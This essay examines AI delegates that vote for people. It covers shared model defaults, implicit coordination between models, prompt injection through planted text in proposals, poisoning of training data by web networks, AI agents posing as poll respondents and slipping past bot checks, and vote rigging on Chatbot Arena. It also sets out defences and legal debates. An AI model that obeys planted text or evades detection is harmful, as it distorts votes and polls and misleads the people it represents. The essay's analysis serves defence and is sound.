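A developer can also change a model's default behaviour without meaning to affect any vote. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games. The models behaved alike in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of how cooperative it was. Over four generations, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The study tested choices in games, not votes, but a similar change in a voting default would shift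 the votes of every delegate using that model at the next update.

Delegates on different models can also form a bloc if they all read the same slanted summary of a proposal. People who fill in their own ballots can form one too. If many of them paste the same question into the same chatbot, their answers may line up even though each person is real and acts alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of online participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using a chatbot.

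### Models that expect others to act as they do

Models might also move together because each expects the others to do the same. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026) analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in games. Models had seemed to cooperate more with copies of themselves. The experiments traced this to the models' expectation that the other player would behave as they did. They cooperated as much with a stranger they expected to behave like them as with a copy.

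The prisoner's dilemma shows why this expectation matters. Each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A player who is sure the other will make the same choice only has to compare those last two outcomes, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

A delegate that expects 99 others to vote as it does might reason as if it controlled 100 ballots. This reasoning could help voters. It might have led the four strategic delegates in the earlier Borda example to vote sincerely instead of electing an option that most of their owners disliked. It could also let delegates unite behind one option without communicating.

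The study's scenarios were games rather than elections, and it offers no evidence that delegates would recognise one another in a vote or put one another ahead of their owners. It does cast doubt on the simple precaution of hiding which model each delegate runs on. If expected behaviour matters more than identity, delegates could still coordinate by guessing how the others will reason. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families, so giving all delegates a single instruction might not work either.

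### Duplicate voters and planted text

One person can deliberately create a bloc by opening many accounts and posing as a different voter in each, as Event Horizon suspected someone had done in its voting pool. Language models make this easier because they can give each account its own history, opinions and style.

Whether someone gains votes by opening extra accounts depends on the voting rule. Most DAOs count votes by tokens, so someone with 100 tokens already has a bloc of 100 votes and gains nothing by spreading the tokens over 100 accounts. Most polls and online petitions count each account equally, so extra accounts add votes.

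An outsider can also influence other people's delegates by planting text where the delegates will read it, such as in a proposal, a forum comment or a web page. The text may give the model an instruction or mislead it about the options. If thousands of delegates read the same page before voting, the planted text could make them vote as a bloc, even though their owners have never heard of the text's author.

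Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how often adversarial text fools models that judge other models' answers. Attacks on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, succeeded up to 73.8 per cent of the time. Text written for one open model worked on another in up to 62.6 per cent of cases, so running delegates on different models is not a complete defence. Commercial models were harder to fool. Judging answers is similar to choosing among options on a ballot, but the study did not test attempts to sway an election.

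Planted text can also reach a model earlier, through its training data. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they seem to be aimed mainly at programs that collect text for training. If this works, it could change a model's default answers to some questions, and so change the ballots of every delegate whose owner has given no view on them. The design of the sites doesn't show how much, if at all, the network has changed any model's answers.

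### Synthetic respondents in polls

The clearest figures on how few false ballots can change a result come from opinion polls. Poll results aren't binding, but they affect which candidates get money and attention, and pollsters count responses much as officials count votes.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to answer online surveys while posing as a person. Each simulated respondent had an age, education, income, home state and a memory of its earlier answers. In 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, the program made ten mistakes.

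A single added instruction could make these respondents answer as a bloc. When Westwood told them to favour the Republicans, the share choosing the Republican in a hypothetical 2028 presidential race rose from 38.3 to 97.3 per cent. When he told them to favour the Democrats, it fell to 1 per cent. The respondents still reported their assigned party loyalties, so a pollster who checked only the balance of parties in the sample would have seen nothing odd.

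Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. At about five cents per response, the price given in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 52 responses would have cost less than three dollars.

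These numbers are small mainly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,599 people, ten extra respondents can overturn a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 can overturn one of about three points. Leads that small are within normal sampling error, so a careful reader would not have treated either candidate as clearly ahead. The more useful figure is the 55 to 97 respondents needed to reverse the lead and push it beyond the margin of error, which is still only 3 to 6 per cent of the sample.

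Averaging several polls offers limited protection. In another of Westwood's simulations, adding fewer than 30 false responses to each of five polls in a series of ten made a narrow lead in the average look like a tie, and no single poll stood out.

Westwood did not add false respondents to any real poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where a company tracks each member's devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is sound. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts that the panel selects for the poll, and that polls recruiting by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

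Later evidence suggests that the danger varies greatly between platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched in person. The five best tests flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help, including agents using an improved version of Westwood's instructions, and 2.4 per cent of the people. On Prolific, 6 per cent of respondents failed at least one of these five tests, compared with 41 per cent on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and between 8 and 20 per cent on the other five platforms. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers, so these figures are not exact counts of agents.

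One agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, escaped detection every time. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and each response cost $6.23. Zhang and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive for someone who wants to earn the $1 payment. It would not deter someone who wants to change a poll, since 97 responses would cost about $600, plus the cost of getting accounts into the panel.

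Agents that answer polls only for the payment can still bias the results if they share a default answer. Westwood's agents, given no political instructions, preferred the Democrat to the Republican by 56 to 38 per cent, partly because slightly more of them had been assigned to the Democrats. If such agents made up 6 per cent of a poll of 1,599 respondents, they would add about 17 votes to the Democratic margin, enough to change the leader in the closest of the seven polls.

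### Vote rigging in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, using the same kind of score as the reward models described earlier. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer or fan has a reason to cheat.

Voting-based leaderboards guard against manipulation mainly by hiding which models users are comparing, but models have recognisable styles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could tell with more than 95 per cent accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. In their simulation, it took 696 false votes to lift the second-placed model to first. An attacker would have had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those votes, because the target model rarely came up.

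Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient approach. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank, and a cheat can use every comparison. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, they report that a few hundred false votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, but larger gains took many more. With 20,000 false votes, models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the cheat used only comparisons involving the chosen model. One model they tracked rose from around 92nd place to 82nd, which matters much less to a developer than a move from fifth to first.

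Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024, and neither tampered with the real ranking. The operators worked with Huang and colleagues on the defences and said, in a reply included in the Huang paper, that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user can vote and a way to detect malicious users, and it was adding logins and another test to separate people from bots.

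Neither the reply nor the simulations establish whether anyone has rigged the ranking, since a successful cheat would try to stay unnoticed and the simulations left out most of the site's protections. The site, now called Arena, has also grown, and reports more than 82 million votes across all its rankings. A few hundred false votes should matter less for a model that already has many votes than for a new model, which starts with none.

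Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards unlikely votes. If past results give one model more than a 70 per cent chance of beating another, the filter drops any vote for the weaker one. This reduced the gain from rigging from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter also discards honest votes, since people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, and it makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

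### A forecast about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026) expect outside interference to become more capable. They describe a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities over time, work towards a shared goal in different styles, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. A swarm could influence what human voters believe and what model voters read without casting any votes, by making an opinion look popular among many unconnected people.

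The article calls these harms "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms and governments respond, and UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical. As a reason for caution about the likely effect, the article cites a Russian organisation's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign's volume was limited because it relied on people to write and post. Swarms would remove this limit, but people may also grow more suspicious of strangers online.

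### Checking that voters are people

The most direct defence against duplicate accounts is proof of personhood, which means showing that each account belongs to a different person. If it works, someone with 100 accounts gets only one vote. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms currently ask for very little evidence of this kind. The platforms where few respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests have sign-up procedures that seem to prevent anyone from enrolling many agents. This is consistent with identity checks working, although those platforms may differ from the others in other ways.

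Schroeder and colleagues list several problems with identity checks. Millions of people online have no identity document, so a strict check would exclude them. Collecting fingerprints or face scans creates a privacy risk. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous to be safe. Criminals can also take over verified accounts, so one check at sign-up is not enough.

One compromise is to let verified people take part under a pseudonym. An organisation checks each person's identity once, then vouches for the account without publishing a name. This protects people from other users, but they still have to trust the organisation. Small fees could also discourage mass accounts, though they would discourage some poor voters too. Polls can use face-to-face interviews, which make AI respondents almost impossible, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*. These interviews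 cost much more than online surveys but exclude nobody for lacking a document.

Proof of personhood does nothing about unplanned blocs. In the earlier example, all 100 ballots belonged to real people with one account each.

### Limits per owner and per model

A limit per owner works only with an identity check. If a DAO capped each account at ten votes without checking identities, someone with 100 tokens could split them across ten accounts. With checks, the cap would reduce the power of large holders, but members would lose some anonymity, and those who had paid for more tokens would object.

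A limit on each model's share of the vote would address shared defaults, but it would sharply reduce the weight of some people's votes. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 voters use delegates on one popular model, and no model may account for more than 10 per cent of the total vote. Each of those 3,000 people would get about a quarter of a vote. Such a rule may suit a vote on a fact, but when models vote on people's behalf, it penalises citizens for the software they chose or could afford. The organiser would also have to know which model everyone uses, and some voters would conceal it.

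It is fairer to limit only the ballots that rest on a model's default answer. A delegate whose owner has said nothing relevant could ask the owner or abstain. In the example, this would remove the bloc of 100 and leave the other 900 delegates unaffected. Owners who don't reply would lose their vote on that question. This approach also requires models to detect when they are guessing, which the models Hosseini and colleagues tested seldom did. An organiser can at least measure the default beforehand by giving each model the ballot without any owner's notes, and publish the answer so that owners can object.

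### Mixing models

Spreading delegates over several models weakens a bloc if the models' defaults are independent. If the 100 ballots in the example were divided equally among ten such models, they would typically move the margin by about 32 votes instead of 100.

Mixing models helps less when their leanings aren't independent. All five assistants in the Spanish test leaned towards the same party, so mixing them would not have removed the lean. Affonso's results suggest that a mix would help more on questions where developers' models differ, such as how far to cooperate.

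Several models can also vote on how to fill in a single ballot, which offers some protection against planted text. In Maloyan's tests, a committee of seven different models cut the success rate of these attacks from 73.8 to 19.3 per cent. The higher figure is for the most vulnerable open model, so the comparison overstates the committee's benefit. Replacing that model with a more resistant one might achieve some of the same gain.

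A delegate built this way needs seven model calls instead of one, so people who rely on a single free model would go without the protection. If the models are commercial services, several companies may also receive the owner's political views. Running open models on the owner's computer would avoid that, but it takes better hardware than many people have, and open models were easier to fool.

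## Whether people should let models vote for them

Even if engineers fixed all these problems, so that a delegate voted accurately, ignored planted text and never joined a bloc, people could still disagree about whether to use one. Supporters think delegates would give citizens and investors a say that they now have mostly in theory. Critics think people must do their own voting, however good the software is.

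### The case for delegates

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on every bill. In a large society nobody has time to read all legislation, so people elect representatives every few years and have little say in between. An agent could read each bill and vote according to its owner's political opinions, moral views and spending priorities. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on any question. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who works for the client but knows more about the subject.

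The plan assumes that engineers first solve the problems of error, bias and safety. Lavi notes that the public could still be manipulated. Constitutional principles would therefore need separate procedures that a temporary majority could not easily use, and citizens might choose which news sources their agents read.

The reply on privacy is weaker. Lavi points out that banks and armies protect their secrets online, and that people now share their politics more freely than they used to. But the secret ballot also makes threats and bribes less effective, because an employer or vote buyer cannot check how someone voted. If an agent stores its owner's opinions and past votes, an employer or vote buyer could demand to see them.

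Lavi worries most about power, because the leaders who set up the system would have to hand their power over to it. Lavi responds with a version of Pascal's wager. If nobody develops the system, it will never be used, but developing it creates at least a small chance that it will be. This argument leaves out the possibility that a government builds the system and keeps control of the agents. Citizens might then have less power than they have under an ordinary parliament.

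*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) makes the more modest proposal that AI represent people who own shares through a fund. The fund's manager usually votes for these investors and knows little about what each of them wants. Some managers let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined a trial of this at Vanguard, a large fund company. The menu may also be too crude to match an investor's views. For example, an investor might support climate proposals everywhere except in the industry they work in, and an AI representative could learn that exception even if no policy on the menu allowed for it.

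The model would estimate how likely each investor is to support a proposal, and the fund would weight the estimates by the money each has invested. Suppose three investors own 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of support at 90, 40 and 40 per cent. Weighted support is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 60 per cent. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, support is 40 per cent. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, but a fund that casts all its votes with the majority would support the proposal under the first and oppose it under the second.

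The low take-up at Vanguard is a problem for this plan too. Fulay and colleagues expect long interviews to make the representatives more accurate, but investors who did not pick a policy from a menu are unlikely to complete one. For most investors, the fund would have to let the model guess their preferences, leave the vote with the manager, or not vote at all.

Fulay and colleagues would eventually like an AI representative to predict how an investor would vote with much more time and knowledge. Mistakes would then be hard to identify, because the operator could answer any objection to a ballot by saying that a better-informed version of the investor would have agreed. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking people to approve such predictions, which would help as long as it happens before the vote.

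### Equality that people can see

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue against letting an AI system read everyone's opinions, work out what the people want, and make binding decisions for them. Their extreme example is Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which briefly interviews one chosen voter and then decides who will run the country. They welcome AI summaries of public opinion as a way for people to understand one another, but not as a replacement for voting.

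One argument against letting models vote for people is that voting lets people see that they are treated as equals. Everyone can understand that each person has one vote and that officials add up the votes, and everyone knows that others understand this too. Nobody can check in this way whether a language model gave each person's opinion equal weight, and people cannot give informed consent to a procedure they do not understand.

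Citizens also need an equal share of control over the government and a way to contest what it does. That requires officials who can explain their decisions consistently and take the blame for them. A model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything and faces no consequences if the justification is wrong. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that authority is legitimate only when the people who grant it can take it back, and they fear that people would stop objecting to a system they believed was wiser than themselves.

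These arguments only partly apply to personal delegates. Under Lavi's plan, each agent casts a separate ballot, and a short program could count the ballots in public. Everyone could still see that each citizen had one vote, but it would be hard to see how each agent arrived at its ballot.

Giving each citizen's model one ballot would not guarantee citizens equal control. A citizen with an inaccurate model would get the wrong ballot more often, and a company whose model fills in missing opinions could influence thousands of ballots. Personal delegates therefore address the objection about counting better than the objection about control.

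### Voting as an act of judgement

So far, both sides have treated a vote as a report of what someone wants, but voting can also be how a person considers a question and makes up their mind. A court would not accept a program's prediction of a juror's verdict in place of the juror, even if the program were always right, because the juror's job is to hear the evidence and decide.

A chapter in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that democracy must remain a human practice of judgement, disagreement and responsibility. Revel and Pénigaud add that people often reach a judgement before they can give all their reasons for it, and that discussion helps them find those reasons. A model that votes for someone has to work from what that person has already managed to express.

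Many people vote for the same party all their lives or copy a list from a leaflet, and officials count their ballots like any others. If voting without much thought is acceptable, a lack of thought is not enough to rule out delegates. That objection is strongest when a delegate replaces thinking that its owner would otherwise have done, and much weaker when the owner would not have voted or somebody else would have voted for them.

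### Would a perfectly accurate delegate be enough?

Even if every model cast the vote its user would have cast, so that the results were the same and nobody was misrepresented, the users would not have decided anything themselves. This hardly matters when a company reappoints its auditors, but it matters a good deal in a vote on going to war, where citizens may have to defend the decision to one another and live with its consequences. After years of delegating, people might also have fewer considered opinions for the models to predict.

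It is also unclear which vote a perfect delegate should predict, because a person might vote one way at first glance, another after an evening's reading and a third after arguing with a neighbour. Discussion changed people's minds in Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment. Revel and Pénigaud note that the same people may vote differently in public and in secret, and that neither result is obviously their real will. The designer has to choose, and the safest choice is the ballot that the owner approves after reading the delegate's reasons, because it is the only one the owner can confirm.

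Even perfect delegates can produce a set of laws that makes no sense. Suppose a country with a balanced budget has three equally large groups of citizens, and their agents vote on three bills:

| Group | Raise spending | Raise taxes | Allow borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | No | No |
| Result | Yes | No | No |

Each group has a workable plan and every agent votes exactly as its owner wishes, but the country still ends up with higher spending and no way to pay for it. Referendums have the same weakness. Members of a parliament can avoid it by negotiating a package. To do the same, agents would need permission to give up something their owners want in exchange for something else, and they would then be bargaining for their owners as well as reporting their views.

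### Human representatives

Members of parliament vote on bills that most of their constituents have never read. If it were always wrong to let someone else judge for you, representative democracy would be wrong too. The objection to letting models vote for people must therefore depend on how models differ from human representatives.

Model delegates give individuals more control over their own vote than members of parliament do, but give the public less opportunity to hold lawmakers to account. A delegate's owner can overrule or replace it immediately, while a single constituent cannot remove a member of parliament. However, a member of parliament can listen to a debate, propose an amendment, defend a vote in public and lose the next election. A delegate could perhaps do some of the debating and explaining, but it has no career or reputation to lose.

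Revel and Pénigaud see a benefit in the distance between representatives and the people. Because nobody mistakes a parliament's decision for the people's own will, citizens remain free to say that parliament misjudged what they wanted. If personal agents voted for citizens, someone who protested against a law might be told that their own agent had voted for it.

A cautious country could start by making the agents' votes advisory. Citizens' agents would vote on a bill before parliament did, and members who voted against the result would have to explain why. This would test Lavi's idea on real legislation while leaving decisions to people who can be held accountable for the laws.

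### Shareholders and token holders

The case for delegates is stronger in company votes than in public elections. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, so these votes don't express people's equality even without delegates. The same is true of most DAOs, where votes follow tokens. Shareholders and token holders who dislike the result can often sell, whereas citizens cannot easily leave their country.

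Delegates also replace less human judgement when they act for small investors in a fund, most of whom leave its votes to the manager. Fulay and colleagues accept that people can gradually lose influence, and the ability to understand decisions, when AI takes over their choices. But small investors have so little influence now that a representative following even a few of their instructions could increase it. This argument does not apply to Proxy IQ, which helps the manager vote and takes no instructions from individual investors.

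Company votes can also affect workers and neighbours who own no shares, and someone saving through a workplace pension may be unable to sell. These are good reasons to supervise delegates carefully, but they don't justify leaving every vote with the fund manager, whose decisions affect the same people.

### Consent and control

Ticking a box when signing up is not enough to show that an owner agrees to how their delegate will vote. The owner should be able to read the delegate's instructions in plain language, for example "oppose pay rises for executives when the company has cut jobs". The same page should list anything the delegate has inferred from the owner's behaviour, marked as a guess, so that the owner can delete it.

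This requirement affects how developers build the delegate. Fulay and colleagues describe two methods: giving a general model a description of the investor, or training a model further on the investor's past choices. Further training may produce a more accurate delegate, but the model stores what it learns as millions of numbers that no owner can read. A written description is the better choice unless the gain in accuracy is large.

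When the instructions do not settle a question, the delegate should ask the voter. Hosseini and colleagues found that models are bad at detecting when they are guessing, so the software should not rely on the delegate to report it. The software could require the delegate to quote the instruction behind each ballot, then check that the quote appears in the voter's instructions. This would catch ballots with missing or invented quotes, but it could not determine whether a real quote supports the vote.

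A delegate that asked too many questions would save its owner little work. With J.P. Morgan's workload, a delegate that asked about 1 per cent of proposals would send its owner about 1,000 questions a year. It would do better to ask about principles that each settle many votes. The owner could also set a monthly limit on questions, after which the delegate abstains whenever it is unsure.

Owners also need a chance to stop a ballot before it counts. Fulay and colleagues want representatives to tell investors about each decision and the reasons for it, and to let them correct misunderstandings. If the notice comes after the vote, a correction can affect only later votes. A delegate should therefore send the owner a draft ballot a few days before voting closes.

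Delegates that ask for approval need a rule for when the owner does not reply. Counting silence as approval could let many mistakes through, since Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents, but counting it as refusal would discard most ballots from the busy people delegates are meant to help. A workable compromise is to count silence as approval only for routine ballots that follow an explicit instruction, and to require the owner to say yes to any others.

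The operator should tell the owner which model the delegate uses, who pays for it, what it read before voting and how it votes when it has no instructions. Other voters should know how many ballots came from delegates and which models produced them, but not how any individual voted. It is hard to give owners control and keep ballots fully secret, because an owner who can inspect a draft ballot can also show it to a vote buyer. This risk is tolerable in most company votes but serious in a public election.

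Somebody also has to be responsible for a wrong ballot. Fulay and colleagues find that the law is unclear about who that is for shareholder votes. A sensible division would make owners responsible for their instructions, the operator for following them and the organiser for the count. The operator would be at fault if the delegate supported a merger it was instructed to oppose, or guessed when it should have asked. If the owner approved a clear draft, the owner would be responsible for the mistake.

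The organiser should allow time for complaints before making the result final, because blaming the right party does not correct the result. If a software fault reversed 300 ballots in a vote between two options, correcting them could change the margin by up to 600 votes. The result can stand if the winner led by more than that. Otherwise, the people affected should vote again.

### The law on casting a ballot

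The law on public elections leaves little room for a model to cast a person's ballot. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, requires a secret ballot. Germany's electoral law requires people to vote personally and forbids representatives from voting for them. Britain, France and the Netherlands allow proxy voting in some circumstances, but the proxy must also be a voter, so a model would not qualify.

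These rules do not stop anyone from asking a chatbot for advice and then filling in the ballot. Brazil also regulates the advice. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the country's highest electoral court, unanimously adopted *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March. It bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when a user asks. They also may not express an electoral preference or favour anyone indirectly. The ban itself applies to the companies and does not forbid voters to ask.

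Judge Nunes Marques, who presented the resolution, said it was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. On 27 July the court (TSE) followed the resolution with *Portaria nº 463* (2026), an order on the compliance plans that internet companies, including providers of generative AI, must draw up.

The ban did not quickly change what chatbots do. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio asked seven chatbots 12 questions, such as who is the best candidate for president, in March and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to 78 per cent. Meta AI accounts for the whole increase, as it went from 0 to 100 per cent after Meta replaced the underlying model in April. The average for the other six fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent. With so few questions, one answer can change a chatbot's score by about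 nine points.

ITS Rio also counted any ranking, because the courts had not settled what the ban covers. Claude, for example, declined to name the best candidate but then listed the main ones with their standing in the polls. The 78 per cent therefore includes answers that did not tell people how to vote.

Just before the October election, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported a survey by the Brazilian institution FGV, which found that AI systems avoided recommending a candidate. But when an answer named both President Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula was named first 98.7 per cent of the time. This need not reflect a political preference, since Lula was ahead in several of the first-round polls that chatbots had quoted in May. One candidate has to be named first, but a strict reading of the ban on prioritising candidates might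 cover even the order of names. Companies could avoid the problem by shuffling the names for each answer.

### The Israeli proposals

Israel has chosen persuasion so far. In October 2026, shortly before the parliamentary election on the 27th, the interim head of the Central Elections Committee proposed five commitments for AI companies in an article that appeared in Mint. (Dean Livne has been the committee's acting director general since May, according to The Times of Israel's *Elections czar gears up to preempt any ‘speck of a claim’*.) Companies would:

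- refuse to recommend a vote, rank parties or score how well a party matches a user, while still explaining and comparing policies
- answer questions about voting procedures from current official sources, with links
- watch for planted material and not treat copies of one claim as separate confirmation
- never use what people have told a chatbot about their health, money or fears to steer their vote
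- publish tests of these safeguards and let independent researchers check them, in Hebrew, Arabic, Russian and English.

These requests have no legal force. The Times of Israel's *Policing only deepfakes, Israel leaves chatbot-trusting voters exposed to real AI threat* reports that the companies concerned are almost entirely unregulated in Israel, where almost nine in ten people use ChatGPT.

The article in Mint argues that a recommendation depends on judgements about values, credibility and trade-offs, and that a personalised answer can hide the assumptions behind it. That is a good reason to refuse a bare recommendation, but a weaker reason to refuse match scores, which tools such as StemWijzer have long given Dutch voters. Those tools ask everyone the same questions, so outsiders can check the scores. A chatbot that passed a similar public test could help people who would never fill in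 a long questionnaire, and a complete ban would prevent that.

The commitment on personal information is sound, but it needs an exception for consent. Someone with a chronic illness may want a chatbot to consider hospital funding when comparing parties. That is different from a company searching that person's old conversations about the illness for a way to influence their vote.

Even under the strictest of these rules, a chatbot could ask voters what they want done about the problem that worries them and then explain what each party proposes, rather than just refuse.
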